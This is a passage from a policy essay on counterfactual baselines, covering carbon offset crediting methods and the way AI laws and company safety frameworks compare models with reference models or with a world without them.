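Auditors can agree on a baseline that is inaccurate. Any two auditors would have found the same regional average for a wet forest in the Southern Cascades, but Badgley and colleagues traced many excess credits to such averages. The regulator had made that error, so an audit of the owner could not have caught it.

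## Repairs that were tried and whether they worked

Even an honest auditor can't correct a bad method, so offset programmes have spent the past few years rewriting their methods. The Paris Agreement's market, the Article 6.4 mechanism, has had a baseline standard since May 2025, and its Supervisory Body has since approved methods for landfill gas, renewable electricity and cookstoves. In the voluntary market, Verra has replaced its old methods for forest-protection projects, and the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM) decides which programmes' methods qualify for its label.

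### Benchmarks in place of arguments

A developer that proposes its own baseline can choose the assumptions that raise it. A performance benchmark removes most of that choice because it is calculated from the emissions of other people's plants. UNFCCC's draft revision of the baseline standard encourages benchmarks for this reason. To set one, an analyst ranks comparable plants by emissions per unit of output and averages the best 20% or a smaller share.

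Suppose ten brick kilns with equal output emit 60, 70, 80 and so on up to 150 tonnes a year, and the baseline is the average of the best two, 65 tonnes. An owner who rebuilds the dirtiest kiln so that it emits 70 tonnes saves 80 tonnes a year but earns no credits, because 70 is still above the baseline. Someone who builds a kiln that emits 50 tonnes earns 15 credits a year, even if they had always planned to build it. The benchmark stops owners from inflating their own baselines, as the refrigerant factories did, but it gives no credit for some real reductions, and the programme still has to test for additionality.

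That test has become more standardised too. The CDM's tool did not define the "reasonable variations" that a project's case had to survive, and the hypothetical wind farm passed with a 10% rise in its tariff but failed with a 15% rise. The Paris market's method for renewables is UNFCCC's *Electricity generation from renewable sources connected to an electricity system*, in force from 30 July 2026. A UNFCCC briefing of the same title (2026) on the final draft gives the variation as 10% in either direction. Two auditors would now agree that the farm passes, but the fixed range would not help them tell whether the developer needed the credits.

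The method also rejects technologies that are already common, judged by their share of the generating capacity added to the grid in the past three years. Of the thresholds that experts compared for the briefing, the strictest was 5% in the least developed countries and small island states and 2.5% elsewhere, and the loosest was 15% and 10%. For solar projects starting in 2025, the strictest thresholds left 87 countries eligible and the loosest left 146. For projects starting in 2021, the strictest would have left 127, so the same thresholds exclude more countries as solar power spreads.

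The experts described a choice between admitting projects that don't need credits and losing projects that need them because, for example, financing is hard to get or the grid needs upgrading. They also considered limiting the method to the least developed countries and small island states, which had only 28 of the 517 new renewable projects that developers had notified the UN about. The experts thought that how widely a technology had spread was probably a better guide than the type of country.

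Standard rules also exclude projects for less obvious reasons. UNFCCC's *Summary of the comments received from stakeholders on the draft mechanism methodology* includes a complaint that a new plant would be ineligible if another had closed on the same site 20 years earlier. The adopted text still requires that no power plant has previously operated on the site.

A benchmark is also only as good as the group behind it, as California's regional averages for forest carbon showed.

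### Discounts for uncertainty

For baselines based on past emissions, the UNFCCC draft gives a formula for how far to set the baseline below the estimate. If B is the estimated baseline, A is the project's expected emissions and u is the uncertainty, the baseline in the first year is the lower of

B × (1 − u) and B − 0.1 × (B − A).

Here u is the distance from the central estimate to the bottom of its 95% confidence interval, as a fraction of the estimate. The other expression ensures that every project loses at least a tenth of its credits. With B at 100 tonnes, the formula gives these results:

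| Expected emissions | Uncertainty | Baseline used | Credits | Credits lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 95 | 45 | 10% |
| 90 | 1% | 99 | 9 | 10% |
| 90 | 5% | 95 | 5 | 50% |
| 90 | 10% | 90 | 0 | 100% |

This can be less strict than the flat 10% cut to the baseline that UN Climate Change used as an example when it announced the standard. It is strictest on projects that achieve little, where baseline errors matter most, but it also excludes some that are real.

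The formula works only if u reflects the real uncertainty. West and colleagues built seven baselines for one Brazilian forest, and a confidence interval around any one of them could easily have missed most of the others. The draft calls for counting uncertainty from assumptions as well as from measurements. If several business-as-usual scenarios are plausible, it requires the most conservative one. This is a sensible way to handle a baseline that can't be determined, but someone still has to decide which scenarios are plausible.

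### Why one discount for everyone fails

A regulator could instead apply a single discount to all projects, which looks simpler. Probst and colleagues estimated that less than 16% of the credits they examined were real, so the regulator could issue 16 credits for every 100 a developer claims. The table applies that cut to their estimates for different types of project.

| Project type | Tonnes truly avoided per 100 credits claimed | Credits after the cut |
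|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 destruction | 68 | 16 |
| Avoided deforestation | 25 | 16 |
| SF6 destruction | 16 | 16 |
| Cookstoves | 11 | 16 |
| Wind power | No significant reduction | 16 |

The refrigerant factories would lose most of the credits they had earned, while wind farms would keep some that they had not.

The estimates cover almost a billion tonnes of credits, about a fifth of all credits issued by then. They draw on 14 studies of 2,346 credited projects and 51 studies of similar projects without credits, according to the Max Planck Society's *Climate Impact of Carbon Crediting Projects Is Substantially Overestimated*. The other four-fifths could be better or worse, and a finding of no significant reduction doesn't prove there was none. The figures also describe credits issued before the current repairs.

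A separate discount for each project type would be fairer, but projects of the same type also differ. Suppose ten landowners each avoid 100 tonnes at a cost of $600, while another ten do nothing. Each of the 20 claims 100 credits, which sell for $10 each. An evaluator correctly finds that half the credits are false, so the regulator halves everyone's credits, and each landowner can now earn only $500. The ten who do the work would lose money, so they leave, but the other ten have almost no costs and stay.

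| What happens | Tonnes truly avoided | Credits issued | False credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 50% discount, if everyone stayed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 50% discount, after landowners with costs leave | 0 | 500 | 500 |

There are fewer false credits than before, but all the remaining credits are false. If scarcity pushed the price above $12, the ten would stay and the discount would work as intended. To choose a discount, a regulator therefore needs to know what the real reductions cost and how the price will respond, as well as past error rates.

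### Baselines that fall every year

Emissions per unit of output often fall without offsets, as owners replace old equipment and governments tighten the law. The UNFCCC draft requires the baseline to fall each year by at least 1% of its first-year level. Only baselines set by a benchmark or the best available technology could be exempted.

If the formula for uncertainty sets the first baseline at 99 tonnes for the project with a baseline of 100 and emissions of 90, the project would earn 9 credits in the first year, 8 in the second and none by the tenth. A project that cuts emissions to 50 tonnes and starts with a baseline of 95 would earn 45 credits in the first year and 36 in the tenth.

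Anyone can check such a schedule, but the 1% is a policy choice, not a forecast. If similar plants would have become 3% cleaner each year anyway, the project would earn more false credits every year. To guard against this, the draft requires developers to recalculate business as usual each year and use it as the baseline whenever it is lower. The drawback is that investors can't know at the outset how many credits a project will earn in its eighth year. The voluntary market is adopting a similar approach. In December 2025, Gold Standard published *Dynamic Downward Adjustment Factor Determination*, a tool for setting baselines below a cautious estimate.

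These cuts don't help much if the project was never additional. The hypothetical wind farm earned 80,000 credits a year under the CDM. With the smallest reductions in the new renewables method, and before any other changes to the calculation, it would earn 72,000 in the first year and 64,800 in the tenth. If the developer would have built the farm anyway, as was probably true of many Indian wind farms, none of those credits represents a real cut in emissions.

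### Measuring comparison forests afterwards

A forecast can't allow for a later government crackdown, fire or fall in the price of beef. A programme can avoid forecasting by choosing comparison plots at the start and waiting to see what happens to them. The UNFCCC draft permits control groups if the method includes statistical tests of how similar they are to the project.

Suppose a project protects 100,000 hectares of forest that each hold 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In one year it loses 0.2% of its forest, while the comparison plots lose 0.4%. The plots give a baseline of 120,000 tonnes, so the project earns 60,000 credits. If the baseline had instead been a forecast loss of 1%, it would have earned 240,000. The next year the government cracks down on illegal clearing, and losses fall to 0.15% in the project and 0.2% in the plots. The project earns only 15,000 credits, although its staff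 may have worked just as hard. Because credits are this hard to predict, it is difficult to borrow against future ones.

The method can also reward luck. If a project has no effect, its forest may still lose a little less than the plots in one year and a little more in another. Suppose these differences follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ and the programme pays for good years but ignores bad ones. The average false credit is then

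σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4σ.

With typical differences of 100 hectares, the project would earn credits for about 40 hectares a year by chance. A programme can prevent this by deducting the shortfall in bad years from later credits.

Displacement is harder to deal with. Suppose a project forest and a neighbouring comparison forest would each have lost 200 hectares, but patrols drive loggers out of the project, so it loses 150 hectares and the comparison forest loses 250. The comparison shows a saving of 100 hectares, but the total loss has not changed. Comparison plots further away avoid the problem, though they may be less similar to the project.

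Researchers discovered much of the over-crediting in forest projects by making this kind of comparison. If programmes had used such comparisons from the start, they would probably have issued far fewer credits. They would also have faced the same arguments about which forests are comparable, with money depending on the answer.

### Dividing one baseline among many projects

Under Verra's older methods, five developers in a state that loses 10,000 hectares of forest a year could each choose a reference region where forest was being cleared quickly and predict a loss of 3,000 hectares a year. Their predictions would total 15,000 hectares, more than the whole state loses.

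VM0048, which Verra published in November 2023, prevents this. Verra obtains data on past deforestation for a whole jurisdiction, such as a country or state, and uses a map of deforestation risk to divide the expected loss among places. If a forest accounts for 4% of the expected loss in this state, its baseline is 400 hectares. The developer no longer chooses the reference region or makes the regional forecast, the two practices that Swinfield and colleagues thought contributed most to over-crediting.

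Errors in the map still leave room for adverse selection. Suppose the map assigns two forests a predicted loss of 400 hectares each, but without a project one would lose 100 hectares and the other 700. The owner of the safer forest can join, change nothing and earn credits for 300 hectares, while the other owner has little reason to join. A government that enrolled its whole territory would avoid this problem, but it would still need a sound forecast of total forest loss.

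Developers also have to wait for Verra's data, and they get too little credit if their forests face a threat that the map misses. Each baseline lasts six years, so a crackdown on deforestation early in that period could leave the baseline too high until the next update.

The ICVCM approved VM0048 in November 2024, a year after its publication, so the council judged its rules rather than a record of results. The large evaluations of forest credits, including those by West, Swinfield, Tang and their colleagues, concern older methods. They support Verra's reasons for the change but can't show whether its new baselines are accurate.

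The council has also given its label to some methods for project types with poor records. It approved three cookstove methods with stricter rules for measuring baseline fuel use and checking whether people use the stoves, according to ESG News' *Global Carbon Standards Body ICVCM Approves Three Clean Cookstove Methods*. After rejecting the existing renewable energy methods in 2024, it approved a revised Verra method, VMR0017, according to the UNFCCC briefing.

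### The first credits under stricter rules

The cookstove project in Myanmar received about 40% fewer credits than the CDM would have issued. It is an early but imperfect test of the Paris market because it used a revised calculation under an older method. The Supervisory Body did not approve new cookstove methods until 9 October 2026.

Even after the cut, the project may have received seven times too many credits, according to an analysis by Plan 1.5, Carbon Market Watch and the Carbon Trading Project at Berkeley, reported in REDD-Monitor's *First Article 6.4 carbon credits from cookstove project in war-torn Myanmar*. If both figures are right, the CDM would have issued nearly 12 credits for each tonne avoided, and the UN should have cut them by about 91%. Carbon Market Watch is a campaign group, so the estimate needs an independent check. At least 130 groups asked for one in October and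 urged the UN to suspend the credits, according to Global Forest Coalition's *Civil society groups call for suspension of first-ever Article 6.4 carbon credits* (2026). They also cited human rights abuses and the war in Myanmar.

The new cookstove methods will still depend on facts that are hard to observe. Arias, Kumbar and Yang (2026), in *New Rules, Old Questions*, point out that families may keep using their old stoves alongside the new ones. Firewood may also come from dead branches or managed woodlots, in which case burning less of it saves less forest. In July, members of UNFCCC's Supervisory Body asked for the reasoning behind a proposed limit in the draft method, which concerned places where more than 4.5% of households already had an equally efficient stove. They also asked whether the figure accounted for sales that speed up over time.

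At the same meeting, the Supervisory Body postponed a review of how well the market delivers an overall cut in global emissions, because it had too little practical experience. It plans to make recommendations to governments in 2027. The experts who drafted the renewables method had not estimated how many credits it would issue compared with the CDM. When asked about this, they said the answer could depend heavily on the context.

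### Whether better methods are enough

Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi (2025), in *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?*, reviewed the research on offsets and found that the most widely used programmes often overstate their effect by a factor of five to ten or more. The problem has persisted since the first credits, despite repeated attempts to fix it. Lezak's institution, Oxford's Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment, calls the problems "intractable" in *Carbon offsets have failed for 25 years* (2025) and reports that the review recommends phasing out most credits except those for permanent carbon dioxide removal.

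The market's incentives make this pessimism reasonable. Sellers earn more from a generous baseline, and many buyers want cheap credits more than accurate ones. False credits harm the climate, but neither side of the sale reliably loses from them, so neither has a steady reason to object. Because participation is voluntary, projects with overly generous baselines are more likely to join, so even errors that average out across all eligible projects can produce excess credits. A new method can close one route to false credits, but developers can then look for another.

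Permanent removal is an exception because its true baseline is usually close to zero. Hardly anyone would pay to take carbon dioxide from the air and bury it without a subsidy or a buyer for the credits. An error of fraction e in a baseline B produces eB false credits, so there are none when B is zero. An auditor can therefore concentrate on how much gas the operator stored and how much the machinery emitted. The credits could still be false if a government subsidy would have paid for the plant anyway.

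People who think offsets can be fixed can point out that some types of project did better than others, which would be odd if the design itself were hopeless. For example, 68% of HFC-23 credits represented real reductions, and projects at nitric acid plants did well in the evaluation of Joint Implementation. Both types destroy a gas that the factory can measure and has little other reason to destroy. Researchers have also identified specific causes of over-crediting in forests that programmes can remove, such as reference regions that were easier to reach than the projects. Malte Toetzke, who worked on the study by Probst and colleagues, told his university, TUM (2024), that credits can be an important investment in projects that are hard to finance otherwise. He would allow credits only for those projects, and expects the resulting higher price to push companies to cut more of their own emissions.

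The two sides disagree more about the large middle of the market, including forests, cookstoves and renewable power, than about gas destruction or permanent removal. Cookstoves are hard to judge even for the critics. A *Nature* briefing that Goreau (2025) circulated lists subsidies for cleaner stoves among the review's few "redeemable efforts", but Probst and colleagues found that only 11% of cookstove credits were real.

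Evaluations of credits issued under the new methods could show which of the two views is right. A stove programme with more applicants than stoves could draw lots to decide which villages receive them first, then measure fuel use in those villages and in the ones still waiting. For forests, evaluators could publish their comparison plots and calculations before the project begins. They should also record who applies and who drops out, since a method that is accurate on average across all forests can still attract the ones it over-credits.

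If better methods are enough, credits issued should roughly match measured reductions across several project types, while the programmes still attract many projects. If the critics are right, large surpluses of credits should persist, or reappear as developers learn the new rules. Credits may also become accurate because the rules exclude nearly every project. That would support both Toetzke's smaller market and the advice, quoted by the Smith School, to "stop expecting carbon offsetting to work at scale".

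## AI rules that refer to a model nobody trained

For several months, the text of SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, compared AI models with one that no company had yet built. Developers would have had to work out for themselves whether their own models were as good as that one. A carbon baseline is also hypothetical, but it concerns a real kiln or forest that an auditor can visit.

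### A leftover phrase

Senator Scott Wiener's bill had two tests for which models it covered. In the 16 April version, the compute test covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The performance test covered any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" than a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". The bill measured performance by the benchmarks commonly used for state-of-the-art models.

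The words "in 2024" were originally part of the compute test. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explains in a footnote that earlier amendments had left them there by mistake and that Wiener had agreed to remove them. Read literally, the test would have covered a model trained in December 2024 but not an identical one trained a month later. The 8 April version deleted the phrase from the compute test but kept it in the performance test.

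The date was useful there because the performance test was meant to account for more efficient training. Without the date, the test would have compared a 2026 model with what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2026, and the comparison would not have reflected the gains in efficiency.

The test also depended on the performance one could expect given a model's training compute, not on the model's actual scores. A developer could therefore apply it before training, but a company whose small model performed surprisingly well might argue that nobody could have expected it.

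### Predicting scores before training

The April bill let developers use another comparison to exempt a covered model from most of the bill's duties. Before training the model, a developer had to determine that it would score lower than some other model on all the relevant benchmarks and would have no greater general capability. The other model had to be already exempt, or be outside the bill's scope and "manifestly" lack hazardous capabilities.

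Here the reference model could be a real one with published scores, but the model under review did not exist yet. The developer had to certify its prediction under penalty of perjury. A developer that made an honest mistake could still comply by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing training and shutting the model down until it met the bill's other requirements.

*Thoughts on SB 1047*, a blog post by a supporter of the bill, predicted that exemptions would be common because the first models above 10^26 operations probably wouldn't be dangerous. Once one company had tested and exempted such a model, others could train weaker models without repeating the work. But the post warned that the words "all benchmarks" could cause trouble because benchmark scores are noisy. If a weaker model had a 95% chance of scoring lower on each of 20 benchmarks, and the results were independent, it would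 score lower on all 20 only 36% of the time. In practice, a weak model tends to do badly on most tests at once, so the chance would be higher, but each added benchmark would still make an exemption harder to get.

The California Chamber of Commerce called the exemption a catch-22, arguing that a developer had to train a model to find out whether it qualified, but could not train the model without knowing. The second point was wrong, because a developer without an exemption could still train the model if it put safeguards in place first, then test the finished model and claim the exemption. The first point is harder to answer, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) also called it confusing that developers had to assess a model before it existed. In June the committee removed the exemption, partly because it thought every developer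 of such large models should carry out a basic risk assessment.

### Applying the performance test in 2026

Suppose the April version had become law, and a company finished training a language model with 1.5 × 10^25 operations in mid-2026. The compute test would not cover the model. To apply the performance test, the company would need to know how well a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024 would have scored.

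xAI's Grok 3 comes close to fitting the description. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models, has estimated that xAI used several times 10^26 operations to train it. Part of the training took place in 2024, and xAI released the model in February 2025. But the clause set no upper limit on operations and did not say whether the reference was the best, the worst or a typical model that fitted the description. Someone could have trained a model on random text with 10^26 operations in 2024, and almost any later model would match it. *Thoughts on SB 1047* recommended specifying the best performance that 2024 methods could achieve with 10^26 operations, which is probably what the drafters meant.

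The company's lawyers would still have these choices to make:

| What the clause left open | Choice that weakens the reference model | Choice that strengthens it |
|---|---|---|
| Whose methods | Those in published papers | The best laboratory's, including its secrets |
| When in 2024 | January | December |
| Training data | Public web pages | Licensed, carefully filtered text |
| Training after the main run | Enough to follow instructions | Long practice on problems with checkable answers |
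| Computation at use | One quick answer | Long reasoning and several attempts |
| Benchmarks | Tests that 2024 models found hard | Tests that they found easy |

The law covers more later models if the reference model is weaker, so the company would argue for the right-hand column and the state would argue for the left.

Some choices about which methods the reference model uses matter a great deal. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which did much better on mathematics and coding problems than its predecessors. A reference model for 2024 could have this ability only if it used methods from late in the year. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures such improvements by the extra training compute needed to raise scores by the same amount. Most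 of the techniques it surveys were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Adding one of them to the reference model could therefore change the result of the comparison as much as a year or two of progress in training.

The Senate Judiciary Committee asked who would decide which benchmarks were "commonly used". From the New World's *Block SB 1047*, which opposed the bill, took the test to mean similar performance on any of several unspecified benchmarks. A court might equally have required similar performance on average. These readings would give different results if the company's model were better than the reference model at coding but worse at law.

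Better data would not resolve most of this, because one analyst could still assume January's training methods and another December's. The legislature could have prevented that by specifying the data, the training recipe and the tests. A regulator could then have checked the comparison directly, which nobody can do for a forest baseline, by training the reference model late, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, or by training much smaller versions and extrapolating.

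### Converting 2024 operations into 2026 operations

A cheaper method is to estimate how much efficiency has improved. If developers need g times less compute each year to reach the same performance, the equivalent compute t years after the reference model is

10^26 / g^t operations.

For the company's model, t is about two years.

| Yearly improvement g | Equivalent compute after two years | Is a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations covered? |
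|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.4 × 10^25 | No |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | No |
| 2.8 | 1.3 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10^24 | Yes |

The answer changes at a g of about 2.6, so the outcome for some companies could depend on the first decimal place of g, which nobody has measured for these years.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), several of them at Epoch AI, made the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a statistical model to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of text prediction. They found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. Their 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a g between 1.8 and 5.3, so either answer is possible for this company.

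Even if everyone agreed on a rate of g = 2.8, moving the reference model from January to December 2024 would nearly triple the equivalent compute.

A single g may not exist. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that efficiency had improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. From a survey of the literature, they estimated that innovations they had not tested added less than another tenfold. Together, these gains come to less than 100-fold, which would make g at most about 1.5 if they came steadily.

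Much of the missing improvement came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which researchers began to do around 2017. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this advantage to the largest models and could then explain a 6,930-fold gain, which is a g of about 2.2. By that estimate, the equivalent compute is 2 × 10^25 operations, and the company's model isn't covered.

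This is a problem for a regulator who hoped to train small versions of the reference model and extrapolate. Small experiments give the right g if an innovation helps equally at every size, but they underestimate g if it helps more at larger sizes. The regulator would also need to know which kind of innovation developers had adopted since 2024. The transformer can't have contributed much to progress after that date, because the leading language models already used it. Both studies stop in 2023, and they measure how well models predict text, which is not quite the "general performance" in the bill.

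The company would know more than the regulator, because AI companies run their own experiments to decide how to use their computing power. The company would also gain by arguing that progress had been slow.

### From performance to cost

Wiener dropped the performance test in June 2024, mainly for a different reason. Critics feared that the test would gradually catch smaller developers, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. Wiener had tried to reassure them in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), writing that the bill applied only to models "today costing over $100 million", including those with capabilities similar to a model trained with 10^26 operations.

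That could not stay true for long. Suppose renting enough computing power for 10^26 operations cost $100 million in 2024 and half as much in 2026. With g at 2.8, a developer could match the reference model in 2026 for about $6 million, which many startups can afford. The performance test was meant to cover such models, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is just as dangerous if it was cheap to train. But Wiener could not keep that test and also promise startups that the bill would never apply to them.

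Some supporters wanted to drop it too. *Thoughts on SB 1047* argued that developers could game benchmarks without making their models much more capable, and that a limit on operations alone would be simpler and would cover only expensive models. The post conceded that models trained with 10^25 operations might one day be dangerous, but considered the trade-off reasonable.

The version of 5 June deleted the performance test and added a condition to the compute test. A model was now covered only if its developer had used more than 10^26 operations and that amount of computing power would cost over $100 million at average market prices. The dollar limit would rise with inflation from 2026.

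Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, complained that a law which would have become stricter over time would now become looser. The example above supports this. At 2026 prices, a developer could use 2 × 10^26 operations before the cost reached $100 million. With two years of better methods, those operations would achieve as much as about 1.6 × 10^27 operations would have in 2024.

| Rule in 2026, with g at 2.8 and computing at half its 2024 price | Operations at which coverage begins | Cost of training |
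|---|---|---|
| April version, performance test | 1.3 × 10^25 | $6 million |
| June version | 2 × 10^26 | $100 million |

Mowshowitz expected the practical harm to be small, since the biggest companies would soon spend far more than $100 million on a model.

The cost condition was also disputed. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) objected that it is not always clear what a training run costs, and that prices fall so fast that a competitor training a model six months later could face different rules. Mowshowitz cites a rough calculation by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100s, an older chip. The same training run could therefore fall on either side of the cost threshold. Still, an auditor could check the number of operations against the company's records and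 the prices against what cloud providers charged. Specifying which chips to price would have settled most of the remaining disagreement.

The Assembly committee tried to restore some flexibility by letting a state agency reset the threshold for the number of operations from 2027. The committee considered it "not unthinkable" that a model trained with 10^25 operations could one day cause the harms the bill was meant to prevent. The agency could not change the $100 million threshold, however, so the legislature would have to amend the law if dangerous models became cheaper than that.

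### The veto

Both conditions remained in the final text, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* reproduces. The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of over $10 million.

By September, the bill contained no imaginary model for Newsom to object to. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he criticised it for using cost and computing power at all to decide which models it covered. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", he wrote, and a law that covered only the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he asked for rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

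The performance test would have solved part of this problem, because it covered smaller models as they caught up. It would not have helped much with specialised models, since a model trained mainly on biology could be dangerous and still do badly on general benchmarks.

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, according to the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 (2025). SB 53, Wiener's next bill, became law in September 2025. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, without comparing it to any other model.

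### Rules tied to models that exist

Other legislators have used real models as the reference. Article 3(64) of the European Union's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. Article 51 classifies a model with such capabilities as posing systemic risk, and its provider must assess and reduce that risk, among other duties.

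This baseline moves, while the one in SB 1047's performance test was fixed to a date. Suppose the best models score 80 on some scale of ability in 2026 and 95 in 2027. A model that scores 80 matches the most advanced models in 2026 but falls short of them in 2027, even though its abilities are just as dangerous. A baseline fixed at 2026 would still cover it. A moving baseline suits a regulator who is mainly worried about abilities that nobody has dealt with before.

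The EU's reference models can at least take a test. But the definition doesn't specify how many models count as the most advanced, or whether a model has to match them at everything. The Act gets round this with a number. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. A provider can try to rebut this by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below the line. It can also amend the threshold as algorithms improve. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine providers since August 2026. (The EU's code of practice adds a comparison with a model already judged safe.)

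The United States briefly had a rule that used the best freely available model as a reference point. In January 2025, the Commerce Department published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a closed model is one whose developer keeps them private. The rule exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since restricting them would achieve little when anyone could download the weights of a better one.

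An exporter and an official could both download that reference model and run the same tests on it. But other companies, including foreign ones, could change the baseline. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the weights of its R1 model within a week of the rule's publication. Each stronger open release would have freed more closed models from control, and an exporter with a middling closed model could have gained by releasing a slightly better open one. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

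New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the computing power for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a larger model's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities at much lower cost. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's SB 53.

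The distillation clause depends mostly on what the developer did. An inspector can look for the larger model's outputs in the training data, although a developer may have unknowingly collected some of them from the web. But the clause would not cover a company that reached the same ability through its own research, even if its model were equally dangerous.

The model in the example above, trained in 2026 with 1.5 × 10^25 operations for $7.5 million, would fare differently under each rule.

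| Rule | Would it cover the model? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 version | Only if g is above about 2.6 | Replaced in June 2024 |
| SB 1047, final version | No | Vetoed |
| EU AI Act | Presumed so, unless the provider rebuts it | In force |
| US export rule | No | Withdrawn before it took effect in practice |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Only if the company distilled it from a covered model | Signed, with amendments agreed |

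The EU Act initially classifies a model by the number of operations used to train it. If the provider instead had to compare its model with the most advanced ones of 2026, which took many times more computing power to train, the model would probably fall well short.

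## AI rules that refer to a world without the model

SB 1047's capability threshold also relied on a comparison with a hypothetical world in which no one had access to the developer's model. That comparison doesn't require an imaginary model from 2024, but someone still has to decide what else people in that world could use. They might have only books and search engines, or also every other AI model.

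Companies call the danger that a model adds, compared with a world without it, its marginal risk, as opposed to the total risk. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious biological attack would be 1% with the tools of 2021, 1.18% with the AI models already on the market, and 1.2% if a new model is added. The new model's marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points against the first baseline and 0.02 against the second. Forest credits involve a similar choice of baseline, since "without the project" can mean without one project or without the whole credit market.

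*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse rather than creates, such as cyberattacks. But it notes that it is often unclear what the baseline should be, including whether it should count a company's own earlier models. If it does, a company could release a risky model and then use it as the baseline for the next one. The paper also recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

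### Baselines with a date

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out when the company must add safeguards against severe harm. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a model that reaches the "High" threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. That was before ChatGPT, so the baseline is in effect a world without chatbots.

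OpenAI kept this wording in its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law. The framework defines the tier below as models with minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", but gives no date for that comparison. As search engines add AI, a model could fit both tiers by being hardly better than a current search engine but much better than the tools of 2021. OpenAI could prevent this by giving both tiers the same date.

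Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, uses a later year. A model meets the policy's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred or so world-leading specialists. A footnote illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The policy gives no date for its other weapons threshold, which a model meets if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make known types of weapon.

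Anthropic had already found that "significantly help" can be hard to apply. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's April document on Claude Opus 4.7, in which the company conceded that, on a literal reading, "many models already" gave significant help with novel weapons. Anthropic said this reading did not match the risk it had in mind, and reworded the threshold in May. The paper also points out that OpenAI's cyberattack thresholds state no counterfactual, whereas Google DeepMind's threshold uses a comparison with a world "without generative AI".

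### Baselines that move

Other policies compare a model with whatever is available when the company assesses it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, examined the safety policies that 13 organisations had published by October 2025. At least six of the organisations explicitly or implicitly measured risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The references vary in strength, and Amazon's policy mentions only "existing tools", which may or may not include other companies' models.

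SB 53, the California law that succeeded SB 1047, uses a different kind of moving baseline. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that a model provides if the public can get it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). The baseline therefore grows as people publish more, but a developer can't excuse its own model by showing that a rival's provides the same information. It could probably cite a web page, although the exclusion doesn't settle whether a page written with an AI model counts. The exclusion also covers only information, and a model can give help that a textbook can't, such as suggesting what went wrong in an experiment from a photograph of it.

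The table combines these examples with a comparison of company policies from the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). All six companies are members of the forum, an industry body.

| Policy or law | What it compares the model with | Does the baseline move? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for known biological and chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 | No |
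| Anthropic, for novel weapons | The best AI models of 2023, as an example | No |
| OpenAI, for adjusting safeguards | A rival's model without comparable safeguards | Yes |
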